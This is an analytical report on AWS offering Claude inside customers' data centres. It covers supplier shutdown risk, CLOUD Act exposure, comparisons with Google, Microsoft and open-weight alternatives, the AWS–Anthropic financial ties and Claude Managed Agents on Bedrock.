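Claude wasn't yet available in AI Factories in June 2026, so nobody has had to shut off Fable in one. AWS very probably could, since it operates both the machines and Bedrock. It could stop the inference program, withhold the decryption key the next time the machines restart, or configure Bedrock to reject requests for Fable.

Having the chips on its own premises wouldn't have exempted a customer from an order like the one in June, which applied to foreign nationals wherever they were. Nearly all of Akbank's employees would be foreign nationals under US law. AWS and Anthropic are American companies and would have to obey such an order. A foreign host could disconnect from AWS to try to keep Claude running, but that would break its contract with AWS, which maintains the machines, and Claude might stop anyway if Bedrock checks permissions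 in the parent Region.

An American host might be able to keep Fable available to employees who are US citizens. Anthropic cut off its American users only because it couldn't tell which users were American, whereas an employer normally knows its employees' nationality. A bank, for example, could restrict access through its own login system, if AWS and the government accepted that as proof of citizenship. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls of this kind.

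Maintenance could also be a problem. An AI Factory in Türkiye might have Turkish technicians, and the same order could bar them from working on a machine that holds Fable's weights if the government treated that work as access to Fable.

A bank can limit the damage by keeping a second approved model ready on the same chips. In June, Opus would have served as a backup for Fable. Keeping a backup takes memory and another round of tests, and it wouldn't help against an order that covered every Claude model.

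### The release pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* a pause in the general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones, until the company's filters against misuse improve. At the same time, he announced a separate six-week delay in training the next model.

The pause applies to new models, so AWS can still supply existing ones such as Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. But a model that Anthropic doesn't release won't reach AWS Regions, and if Cornelißen is right about how delivery works, it won't reach AI Factories either. A bank that ordered an installation in December 2026 and waited the estimated three to six months might have much the same choice of models at the end of the wait as at the start. Smaller models, such as a new Haiku, might still appear during that time if Anthropic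 doesn't count them as frontier models.

A long pause in releases could help the bank's risk department. AWS says model makers usually retire a model after newer versions become available, so with fewer releases, the current models could stay available longer and the bank could need fewer rounds of tests. A pause wouldn't help with Sonnet 4.5, which already has an end date and several successors.

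Anthropic could still give a new model to selected partners during a pause in general release, as it does with Mythos. AI Factory customers might hope to be included, since they are large and AWS knows them well. But Anthropic can't see the prompts they send, so it would be hard to trust them with a model whose filters aren't ready.

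## How much independence does the customer gain, compared with the alternatives?

An AI Factory gives a customer much more control over where its data is than over whether Claude keeps running. Cornelißen compares it to a cage that the customer has moved into its own building while AWS and Anthropic keep the key. Customers that only want their data to stay confidential and on site won't mind this, but those that want to be independent of American companies will mind a great deal.

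Sellers use the word "sovereignty" for both wishes. *Scientific simulation meets AI sovereignty and the CLOUD Act* (Anthony, 2026) describes a buyer's guide from theCUBE Research that divides sovereignty into territorial, operational, technological, legal and financial control. For a bank choosing an AI system, four plainer questions cover most of this. Where is the data? Who can read it? Which governments can demand it? Does the system keep working if a supplier stops supplying it?

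### How an AI Factory does on the four questions

An AI Factory's greatest strength is control over where data is kept and processed. Claude processes prompts and answers in the customer's building, so a bank that keeps its logs and files on its own machines can satisfy a strict data residency rule. KBY Technologies notes that for these data the legal question of transfers abroad "largely falls away".

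AWS promises Zero Operator Access, meaning that its operators cannot read customers' data during inference. This would be good protection, but no independent firm is known to have tested it in an AI Factory. Claude Fable is an exception because AWS stores its prompts for up to 30 days and AWS staff may review them.

The customer's own government can demand the data from the customer, wherever the machines are. The US government may also be able to demand some of it from AWS under the CLOUD Act.

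An AI Factory protects the customer least if a supplier stops providing its part of the service. If AWS's staff left, Claude would probably stop working eventually, and the bank would have a hall full of chips it couldn't use. Customers have already experienced an interruption in supply, when a US government order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two Claude models for 19 days.

A customer that keeps its data in its own country may still depend on engineers abroad. In theCUBE's guide, analyst Amit Eyal Govrin gives the example of a German company that uses AWS's Frankfurt Region. The data is in Germany, but if the Region fails at night, the alert may go to an engineer in Seattle or Hyderabad. The engineers who maintain an AI Factory remotely could also be in another country.

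### What the CLOUD Act requires

The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, is a US law from March 2018. It grew out of a dispute over a US warrant for emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland. Microsoft argued that the warrant didn't apply abroad, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress changed the law before the Supreme Court could decide the case.

The Act applies to companies under US jurisdiction that provide communication services, or that offer computer storage or processing to the public over a network. AWS is clearly such a company. An installation reserved for one bank probably still counts as part of an offer to the public, because AWS sells AI Factories to anyone who qualifies, though a lawyer might argue otherwise. The Act can also apply to a European cloud company that does enough business in the United States.

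Such a company must obey a valid order for data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is in the United States or abroad. The Act doesn't let officials browse a provider's machines. Investigators in a criminal case normally need a warrant to get the content of a customer's files, and a judge issues one only if there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime.

The Act doesn't define possession, custody or control, so courts rely on older cases about documents. Possession means that a company has the data itself, and custody means that it looks after the data for someone else. Control, the broadest of the three, means that a company has a legal right to obtain the data, and many US courts also count the practical ability to obtain it. A parent company may have to produce files that a foreign subsidiary holds, because it can tell the subsidiary to send them.

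### Can a US order reach data that AWS can't read?

Cornelißen calls this a legal question that AWS and Anthropic don't answer in their announcements. It has different answers for different kinds of data.

Suppose US investigators want the loan files that a Turkish bank gave to Claude in its AI Factory last month. If the bank used Opus and AWS stored nothing, AWS has nothing to hand over, because it held the text only in its machines' memory for a few seconds. Anthropic never received the files. The investigators would have to ask the bank for them or ask the Turkish authorities for help.

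It is less certain whether prosecutors could get the bank's future prompts. AWS writes the software, so they could argue that AWS can change it to save those prompts. The CLOUD Act probably doesn't go that far. The US Justice Department said in 2019 that the Act is neutral on encryption and gives officials no new power to make providers decrypt data. But officials might try another law. In 2016 the US government used a statute from 1789 to seek an order that would have made Apple write software to unlock an attacker's iPhone. It dropped the case when it found another way into the phone, so the courts never settled how much new software a company can be made to write.

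Stored Fable prompts are the least protected. AWS keeps them, and its staff may read them, so AWS would find it hard to deny possession or control of them. It would make little difference whether the copies were in the bank's building or the parent Region. The same is true of files in S3, unless the customer has encrypted them with keys that AWS can't use. Orders can also cover records about a customer, such as which account called Claude and when.

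A bank worried about orders from American authorities can do a good deal to protect itself by avoiding Fable, keeping its logs on its own machines, and keeping files out of AWS's storage services or encrypting them first. These steps protect it better than a clause in the contract, because AWS can't promise to disobey a court.

### AWS and its European critics

AWS argues that the danger is much smaller than Europeans tend to think. It points out that orders need a legal basis, that it challenges those it considers too broad, and that the CLOUD Act also covers foreign companies that do business in the United States. In 2025 it said that no request since it began counting in 2020 had led it to give the US government content that business or government customers stored outside the United States. It adds that Nitro and customer-held encryption keys can leave it with nothing readable to disclose.

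European critics mostly object to what US law permits, regardless of how often officials use it. The European Union's data protection authorities advised in 2019 that a US order alone is generally not a lawful reason to send personal data to the United States. A provider that received such an order might have to break either US or European law. In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without French approval. He said he couldn't, but that it had never happened. AWS is subject to the same US law as Microsoft.

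Both sides can be right, since AWS describes its record and the critics describe a legal power. The record should reassure a hospital that mainly fears routine disclosure, but it should reassure a defence ministry less, because another government would be much more interested in the ministry's files.

AWS isn't unusual here. Govrin's team graded 40 offerings from seven large cloud providers on 17 yes-or-no tests, and Anthony reports that none of the providers had a solution to the CLOUD Act. The guide came out in November 2026, before AWS offered Claude in AI Factories.

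### Compared with Claude in an AWS Region

A customer that moves from a Region to an AI Factory gains little legal independence. AWS operates the inference in both cases, and the same American companies can receive the same legal orders. Both arrangements also depend on Anthropic's willingness to supply the model.

The gain in confidentiality is also limited, because Amazon claims Zero Operator Access for Bedrock inference in general, not only on site. Anthropic's *Claude on AWS* describes prompts, answers and inference as staying inside an AWS security boundary when customers use Bedrock. With an AI Factory, the customer also knows which building houses the chips and doesn't share them with other customers.

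A Region is also easier to leave. A company that uses Claude in a Region can switch its programs to another supplier. An AI Factory customer has prepared a hall, waited months for the equipment and probably signed a long contract. Anthony reports that companies fear success with AI more than failure, because they may become locked in to the supplier of a system they come to rely on.

AWS also has a separate sovereign Region in Brandenburg, Germany, staffed by EU citizens. Before the launch, the research firm Forrester expected it to solve the problem of advanced data residency and controls. That would address Govrin's worry about who answers the alert. But AWS owns the Region, so European staff and a European building don't by themselves protect it from an order to the American parent company.

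### What Google offers

Google already offers a closed model on the "air-gapped" version of Google Distributed Cloud, which has no network connection to Google or the internet. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud*, reports that the model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, became generally available there in October 2026. Customers can also run open models from the Gemma and Mistral families on the platform, using Nvidia B300 systems.

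Running Gemini on a disconnected site makes the customer much less dependent on its supplier than an AI Factory does. Google couldn't withdraw the model over a network, and a cut cable wouldn't stop it running. New versions have to be brought in by a controlled route, so whoever runs the site can decide when to install them. The customer still needs Google for repairs, security fixes and better models, and the licence may expire.

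Google's option gives the customer a less capable model. Flash is Google's line of fast, cheaper models, and Google recommends this one for quick reasoning and for work that mixes text with images or sound. That may be enough for an intelligence agency that wants to search recordings, although a new search tool for text, audio and video on the same platform is still in preview. An AI Factory offers Claude Opus, which is much more capable, and in some countries Fable.

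Google is also preparing a second option, for customers who can accept a connection but don't want Google to control it. *Google prepara Gemini para ambientes de nuvem isolados e altamente seguros* (Fraga, 2026) reported in November that Gemini would come to Google Cloud Dedicated, a cloud that local partners run for customers with sovereignty requirements. In Europe, Google relies on the French defence company Thales, its subsidiary S3NS and other partners, according to LeMagIT's *Cloud « souverain »* (2026).

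Google's terms give more independence than anything AWS has published for AI Factories. *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026) reports that the local operator can keep the system running for up to 12 months if the connection to Google breaks completely. In an extreme case, the operator can also block Google's updates. Customers or partners can hold the main encryption keys outside Google's infrastructure. If a French company ran the machines and held the keys, Google could argue more strongly that it has no control over the data, although a US court might consider how much influence Google keeps.

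Twelve months is long enough to outlast an interruption like the one in June, or to move to another supplier. The independence is temporary, because a system without security fixes becomes more dangerous every month.

But Gemini isn't available there yet. 葉 reports that Google has given no launch date, and that it warned partners in strictly regulated countries such as France not to promise customers that existing approvals will cover Gemini. It's also unclear whether the 12 months will apply to Gemini itself. If they do, Google will be letting another company run its model for a year with no means of withdrawing it.

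### What Microsoft offers

Microsoft and Google work through local companies. Forrester wrote after AWS's 2025 conference that both use partnerships and joint ventures to deal with the danger of a "kill switch", a supplier's power to turn off a customer's systems from abroad. AWS prefers to run its sovereign services itself.

In France, Orange and Capgemini set up a company called Bleu to run Microsoft's cloud services. In Germany, the SAP subsidiary Delos Cloud does this for public authorities. In June 2025, Microsoft announced a Sovereign Private Cloud, which puts some of its services on machines in a customer's or partner's data centre.

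Which models a cloud offers matters more to an AI buyer than the cloud's brand. A private cloud that can host only open-weight models is more an alternative to the customer's own servers than to Claude in an AI Factory. The buyer needs to find out from Microsoft which closed models run on site, and whether they still work if the customer disconnects them.

KBY Technologies expects both Google and Microsoft to respond to AWS. Google had in fact moved first, with its October release.

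### The options side by side

The table leaves out Google Cloud Dedicated, which doesn't have Gemini yet, and Microsoft, whose terms vary by partner. The scores come from an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis uses to compare models over time.

| | Claude in an AI Factory | Claude in an AWS Region | Gemini on air-gapped Google Distributed Cloud | Open-weight model on the customer's own machines |
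|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who operates it | AWS | AWS | Google or a partner, depending on the contract | The customer |
| Who holds the weights | AWS, in the customer's building | AWS, in its own data centres | The model belongs to Google, with a copy on site | The customer |
| Works disconnected | Not offered, as far as AWS and Anthropic have said | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who controls updates | Anthropic and AWS | Anthropic and AWS | Google releases them, and the site's operator installs them | The customer |
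| Capability in December 2026 | Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, with Fable in some countries | The same families, including Fable 5.2 (score 368) | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro (337) or Amazon Ergo (323) |

Only the arrangement in the last column lets the customer carry on indefinitely without its supplier. Open weights alone are not enough, because if a bank ran an open-weight model on machines that AWS operated, AWS could still stop the machines.

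### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed model at the start of December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a public closed model first reached the same score on the index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, scored 337 on 3 December, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, which Fable 5 had reached about six months (177 days) earlier.

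These gaps grow by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on 4 November. Over the past two years, several leading open models were two to six months behind at launch.

The gap also depends on the task. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures a longer delay in cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. A bank that wants to search its own software for weaknesses would give up more by using an open-weight model than a bank that wants summaries of loan files.

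Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) expresses the delay as a difference in task length. It uses data from the evaluator METR, which measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For closed models this length doubled about every 5.5 months, and open models were about 4.4 months behind, so the length for closed models was about 1.74 times that for open ones (2^(4.4/5.5)). If a closed model succeeds at half of all 12-hour tasks, an open model from the same month succeeds at half of those that take about seven hours. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it has an interest in a small gap, but its estimate is close to Raschka's.

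For much office work, Kimi's three-month delay hardly matters. If Claude was good enough to summarise loan files in September, a model of the same strength is good enough in December. The bank's risk department may need four months to approve a new model anyway.

Raschka's comparison is also with Fable, which some AI Factory customers can't get. For them, the relevant comparison is between Kimi and Opus on their own documents, which may show a smaller difference. The gap could also shrink while they wait for their equipment. If Anthropic's pause in releasing frontier models lasts and open models keep improving at their recent pace, a bank that receives its AI Factory in spring 2027 could find that an open-weight model matches the best Claude model available on it.

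### What it takes to run one well

Amazon's *AWS re:Invent 2026* (2026) describes Ergo as a fast, cost-effective model for software engineering and agents. Raschka's catalogue of models lists it with 1.1 trillion weights, of which it uses 55 billion for each fragment of text. This design reduces the computation Ergo needs but not the memory, so a customer would have to buy a machine that can hold all the weights in memory.

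At one byte per weight, Ergo takes up 1.1 terabytes. A server with eight 288-gigabyte accelerators has about 2.3 terabytes of memory, so it could hold one copy and have roughly half left for the text employees are working on. At two bytes per weight, the model would fill almost the whole server, so the bank would need a second one. The bank would also want a spare server in case one failed, and more copies of the model if many employees used it at once.

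A customer with the money can find the hardware easily enough. TechTarget lists Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Oracle, Broadcom and IBM among the companies that sell on-site AI systems like AWS's. The analyst Steven Dickens told TechTarget in 2025 that Dell, Lenovo and HPE had already been focusing on this market for two years.

Qualified engineers may be harder to find. Wheatley points out that a company running AI on its premises needs them to set up the equipment and keep it going. Keeping one on duty at all times takes more than four people working 40-hour weeks, or about six allowing for holidays and illness. They would have to replace broken parts, update the software that runs the model, and divide its capacity among users when demand is high.

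The bank would also take over work that Anthropic does for Claude. It would have to test each new model for errors and dangerous behaviour, set up filters, and watch for employees or intruders who misuse the model. Nobody outside the bank would warn it of a faulty version. Even an open model would probably come without a full account of its training data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided one.

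In return, the bank could keep a version for as long as it liked, which would suit its risk department. It could retrain the model on its own documents. No supplier could withdraw the weights remotely, although the bank would still have to obey the licence.

Even a customer that runs an open-weight model on its own servers isn't completely independent. Most AI servers contain chips from Nvidia, an American company, so export controls could block replacements. Governments might also restrict open-weight models. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in summer 2026 and decided against it, and *AWS unveils Ergo, its US-made, open-weight AI model* (Moore, 2026) discusses Ergo's launch in the context of worries about a global crackdown. A ban could make it illegal for a bank to use its copy, but couldn't stop the copy from working. A customer that distrusts Chinese software can choose Ergo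 and accept a gap of six months instead of three.

A customer without a data hall could rent an open model from a European host. Cornelißen mentions a new service from the German company Hetzner. The data would leave the building, but the customer wouldn't depend on an American cloud company.

### Is confidentiality enough?

Cornelißen considers the AWS offering real progress for large organisations with their own data centres, because they get a much better answer when they ask whether the provider sees their data. But it doesn't help them if the provider is no longer willing or allowed to supply them. He thinks customers who take that danger seriously have to use open models.

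Many regulated customers could reasonably say they never asked for independence. A bank already depends on foreign companies for chips, databases and payment networks. Its regulator wants to know where customer data goes, and its lawyers want to prevent a leak. If the bank loses Claude for 19 days, its staff can read loan files themselves, but it can't undo a leak. Such a bank is better off with the strongest model it can legally use on its data than with a weaker one that nobody can switch off.

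The reply is convincing as long as the staff can still do the work. It becomes less convincing as a bank builds more of its business around Claude, because after two years the people who used to read loan files may have left. Forrester also found that health and financial companies refuse to build AI in the cloud if it means giving up autonomy and control, which suggests that some want more than confidentiality. They may be disappointed by how much control AWS keeps.

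Governments have less reason to accept this trade-off. A tax office that lost Claude could go back to older methods for a few weeks, but an army that relied on Claude to plan its supplies could lose it during a dispute with Washington. The army would be better off with a weaker model on machines its own staff can run.

A customer can combine Claude with a backup it controls. A bank, for example, could use Claude in an AI Factory for daily work and keep an open-weight model on a few of its own servers, outside AWS's control. The backup only has to handle urgent tasks, such as helping customers who have lost their cards. This arrangement costs more, and the bank has to test both models, but it gives the bank a stronger negotiating position when its AWS contract is up for renewal. The bank can check whether the backup is good enough by turning Claude off for a day.

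## What does the offering show about the relationship between AWS and Anthropic?

AWS and Anthropic depend heavily on each other, but neither works exclusively with the other. Amazon owns about a seventh of Anthropic, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with AWS. Yet AWS also puts OpenAI's models in customers' buildings, and Anthropic has promised to spend even more with Google.

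Outsiders can find figures on the relationship because Anthropic had to disclose its finances and main contracts to investors before it listed its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026. The disclosures are in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October and later amended. The listing raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

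### What each company pays the other

Amazon began investing in Anthropic in 2023. By the end of 2025 it had invested $8 billion through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026 it bought $10 billion of shares in two funding rounds, bringing its total investment to $18 billion by 30 June. Amazon may have invested more since.

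A financing agreement provides for a further $15 billion. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the money becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, and the agreement expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing, which would be in May 2029. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic published the contract with the capacity targets blacked out.

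Anthropic made its spending commitment to AWS in April 2026. Early reports put it at more than $100 billion over ten years, and *AI agents become the new developers AWS must win at re:Invent* (Knight, 2026) gives both that figure and "$110 billion-plus". *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the contractual minimum as $110.0 billion. If Anthropic has spent less than that by the end of the contract, it must pay the difference, even if it didn't use the capacity. It can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't remedy the breach.

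| Who pays whom | For what | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon pays Anthropic | Convertible notes | $8 billion | Third quarter of 2023 to fourth quarter of 2025 |
| Amazon pays Anthropic | Series G and Series H shares | $10 billion | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Amazon pays Anthropic | Further financing | Up to $15 billion | As Amazon delivers capacity |
| Anthropic pays Amazon | AWS computing | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
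| AWS passes on customers' payments to Anthropic | Use of Claude, after AWS's fees | Not published | Continuing |

Some of Amazon's investment therefore comes back to Amazon as payment for computing. Spread evenly, the minimum is $11 billion a year, so the first $18 billion would cover about 20 months of it. But the whole commitment is six times what Amazon had invested by June, so most of the money will have to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

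Amazon's investment has already paid off on paper. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). Shortly before the sale, Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). That stake would be worth about $220 billion, or twelve times the $18 billion. Rijo's article mentions a 12% cap on Amazon's stake, which doesn't fit the projection unless the cap covers only some purchases or uses a different measure.

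These gains are large even by Amazon's standards. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon's entire business made an operating profit of $28.1 billion in the third quarter, and Amazon (2026) called its margin for that quarter its best ever.

Amazon's stake gives it almost no formal power over Anthropic. Its shares belong to a class that Anthropic created mainly for business partners, and they carry no votes except where the law requires it. The founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and an independent trust generally elects most of the directors. So Amazon couldn't have used its shares to make Anthropic put Claude's weights in customers' buildings. If Amazon put any pressure on Anthropic, it did so as a supplier of computing and a seller of Claude.

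### Who needs the other more?

AWS could lose Anthropic's business and still be an enormous company. Anthropic's average minimum payment is about 6% of AWS's revenue, which ran at an annual rate of $184 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The loss would hurt AWS's future revenue more, since Anthropic's commitment makes up about 19% of its backlog, by Sean's calculation. The backlog is the work that customers have ordered but not yet received.

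Anthropic doesn't rely on AWS for most of its computing. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), it has signed for $895.4 billion of computing and infrastructure. Its minimum commitment to Amazon is about 12% of that total.

Anthropic depends more on cloud companies for sales. Their marketplaces brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $14.6 billion. The cloud company bills the customer, takes a fee and passes on the rest. Anthropic's figure combines Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so nobody outside the companies can work out Amazon's share.

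The share seems to be falling. It was 48% in the first half of 2026 but only 44% over the first nine months, so it must have been about 40% in the third quarter. Anthropic is apparently getting better at selling Claude without help from cloud providers, although one quarter is weak evidence.

PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, warned before the listing that Amazon and Google were both Anthropic's largest investors and its largest sources of revenue, so Anthropic could lose investment and revenue at once if either pulled back. The listing has reduced the investment risk, because Anthropic can now sell shares to the public and already held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It could do without Amazon's remaining $15 billion, but it would have more trouble replacing AWS's sales staff and existing contracts with large companies.

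### Trainium's part in the relationship

Amazon's chip business also gives it an interest in Anthropic. The April agreement covers Amazon's Trainium chips and up to five gigawatts of capacity, according to the newsletter Augment Pulse. That maximum is about 17 times the 300 megawatts of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, which Anthropic rents from Elon Musk's xAI.

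Anthropic is a valuable customer for a new chip such as AWS's Trainium. Most companies that write their own AI software have written it for Nvidia's GPUs and would rather avoid the work of moving it to another chip. If a leading AI developer has done that work and runs its models on Trainium, other buyers have less reason to doubt that the chip is good enough. AWS and Anthropic had already worked together on Trainium in Project Rainier, but neither company has published how much of Claude's training or inference runs on Trainium today.

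Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, report that Trainium3 delivers more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 on the InferenceX benchmark, which is further evidence that the chip is competitive. They expect Amazon to do well selling chips to outside companies because its competitors charge such high markups.

Those sales are due to start in 2027. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that customers kept asking for Trainium outside AWS and that Amazon meant to offer it there by the end of that year, according to 鲍 (2026, *现金流"烧穿了"！亚马逊电话会*). AI Factories already put Trainium in other companies' buildings, but AWS operates those machines. A company that bought the chips outright could presumably run them itself.

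AWS may not entirely welcome the sale of Trainium servers to customers. As Xie and colleagues explain, Amazon moved its chip unit out of AWS in December 2025, and the unit now reports to Jassy and has its own profit and loss account. If a bank bought Trainium servers and ran an open-weight model on them, the chip unit would make a sale, but AWS would lose a possible AI Factory customer and Anthropic a possible user of Claude. The bank couldn't run Claude on those servers unless Anthropic agreed to put its weights on machines that AWS doesn't operate, and there is no sign that it would.

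### Three ways to buy Claude from AWS

A company that wants to buy Claude through AWS now has three main choices. They look similar on an invoice but may differ in which company runs the model.

| | Bedrock in an AWS Region | Claude Platform on AWS | AI Factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who operates the service | AWS | Anthropic | AWS |
| Who processes the prompts | AWS, in its own data centres | Anthropic, outside AWS's security boundary | AWS, in the customer's building |
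| Who bills the customer | AWS | AWS | Probably AWS |
| When new features arrive | Sometimes later than on Anthropic's own service | The same day as on Anthropic's own service | No published schedule |

AWS probably bills customers for the AI Factory, since it runs the equipment and Bedrock and customers arrange the contract with their AWS account team. The companies haven't said whether one price covers both the equipment and the use of Claude or each is charged separately.

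Anthropic calls Claude Platform on AWS the first of its kind for the company. Customers also get test versions of new features. Buying it through AWS is attractive partly for financial reasons. Large customers often commit to spending a certain amount with AWS over several years in return for a discount, and all their spending on this platform counts towards that commitment. Forlex, for example, could use some of its AWS commitment to pay for Claude.

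Within one year, Anthropic took over more of the work for some AWS customers and, with the AI Factory, handed over almost all of it for others. This looks like a division of customers rather than a change of policy. Customers who want the newest features can deal with Anthropic, while those who care most about where their data goes can stay with AWS.

### Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock

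The second product in the December announcement, Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, extends the same arrangement from Claude's weights to the software around them. AWS opened the preview on 1 December in 14 Regions across the Americas, Europe and Asia-Pacific, according to oaoage's *Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

Anthropic built the harness in this service and tuned it for Claude, and AWS runs it. A harness is a program that gives a language model its task, carries out the actions specified in the model's replies, and sends back the results. The model needs a harness for longer work because it can only write text by itself. Together, the model and harness make an agent.

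Suppose a bank's auditors want proof that everyone who left the bank last year lost access to the payment system. The harness gives Claude the task, and Claude asks for a list of the people who left. A tool in the bank's AWS account fetches the list, and the harness passes it to Claude. Claude then writes a short program, which also runs in the bank's account, to compare the list with the payment system's login records. After perhaps a hundred such steps, Claude writes its report.

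Bedrock keeps the session history, so the agent can resume where it stopped if something crashes on step 60. It also keeps the agent's memory, which holds notes for later jobs, such as which of two staff databases is out of date. The bank uses its usual AWS permissions to control what each agent may do in each session, and can follow the agent's actions in its AWS logs. Inputs and outputs stay within AWS, as *AWS 联合 Anthropic 推出 Claude Managed Agents* (杨, 2026) also reports, but this means AWS's cloud rather than the bank's building.

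The harness costs nothing extra. Customers pay for the Claude models their agents use and for AWS resources, such as the computers that run the tools. An agent that calls Claude a hundred times to finish one job uses the model far more than an employee who asks one question, so both companies can afford not to charge for the harness.

### What Anthropic gives up by letting AWS run its agents

Anthropic can't observe these agents directly. When an agent on Anthropic's own service gets stuck in a loop or misuses a tool, Anthropic may be able to find out why, depending on the customer's privacy settings. On Bedrock, the session history is kept in an environment that AWS runs, so Anthropic would have to learn about failures from AWS or from customers who complain.

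Anthropic probably also loses some control over updates. *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) explains that a harness contains assumptions about what Claude can't do, and that these go out of date as Claude improves. For instance, a harness might split every job into small pieces because an earlier Claude lost track of long ones, but a better Claude might finish faster if given the whole job. Anthropic can update the harness on its own service at any time, but AWS has to install any update on Bedrock. If AWS tests each update for several weeks, Bedrock's customers could be using a harness designed for the previous model.

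Anthropic kept the interfaces between the system's parts stable so that engineers can replace the harness without rebuilding the tools. This should also make the system easier for another company to operate, although Anthropic didn't give that as a reason.

In return, Anthropic gets agents into companies that have approved AWS, but not Anthropic, to handle their data. It also gets some protection against being replaced. On Bedrock, a customer with a simple program can try another company's model by changing the model's name and adjusting the instructions. To switch, a customer that has built fifty agents on a harness made for Claude would have to rebuild and retest them. The service is therefore likely to help keep customers, which would benefit Anthropic more than AWS, though neither company has described it as a way to do so.

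AWS isn't the only company that may run this software outside Anthropic's own service. On 12 November, in *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026), Anthropic invited a limited group of customers to run its managed agents in their own cloud or on their own premises. The invitation presumably didn't cover the model, since Amazon said three weeks later that Claude's inference was running in customers' data centres for the first time.

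The two offers might work well together. A bank could run Anthropic's agent software on its own servers and have it call Claude in an AI Factory in the same building, so the memory, session history and inference would all stay there. It isn't clear whether Anthropic supports this combination, so a bank that wants agents for its loan files would need to ask.

### How special is the relationship?

AWS offers OpenAI's models in AI Factories as well as Anthropic's, and *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (Boero, 2026) mentions both companies together. A customer could in principle use both Claude and an OpenAI model in the same AI Factory, if its chips had enough memory.

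AWS also worked closely with OpenAI at the same conference. *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS is adding OpenAI's security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to Bedrock and plans to use it in one of its own products to find weaknesses in code. Anthropic sells models for the same kind of work.

Amazon also released its own open-weight model, Ergo, in the same week. It therefore offers the same customers a choice between Claude on machines that AWS operates and Ergo on machines that they can operate themselves, and Anthropic earns nothing if they choose Ergo.

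This fits Jassy's view of the market. He expects six to eight leading models of similar strength within two or three years, and he expects most companies to use several of them, sometimes in the same application. If Amazon believes this, it would want every good model on Bedrock and would be foolish to favour one. It would still want Anthropic to do well because it owns shares in the company.

Anthropic spreads its business just as widely. It has promised Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and June 2033. Further use of Google's TPU chips from 2028 to 2031 could cost another $125 billion to $150 billion. Anthropic also pays xAI $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1, or $15 billion a year, which is more than the average annual minimum it owes Amazon.

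Google is nearly as large a shareholder as Amazon, with a projected 13.7% stake. It receives the same non-voting shares and, like Amazon, sells Claude alongside its own models. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

AWS was the first company Anthropic allowed to run Claude's inference inside customers' data centres. In doing so, Anthropic placed considerable trust in a partner that also sells competing models. But another company might also meet Anthropic's security requirements.

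### Does AWS have an exclusive right to install Claude?

It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic has promised to offer on-site Claude only through AWS. Amazon's phrase "for the first time" means only that nobody had offered it before.

The contracts that Anthropic published with its share listing don't settle the matter. Rijo's summary covers financing agreements with Amazon, Google and the chipmaker Broadcom, along with equity plans, office leases and a chip lease, but no contract for selling Claude through Bedrock. An exclusive right would most naturally appear in such a contract. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it published.

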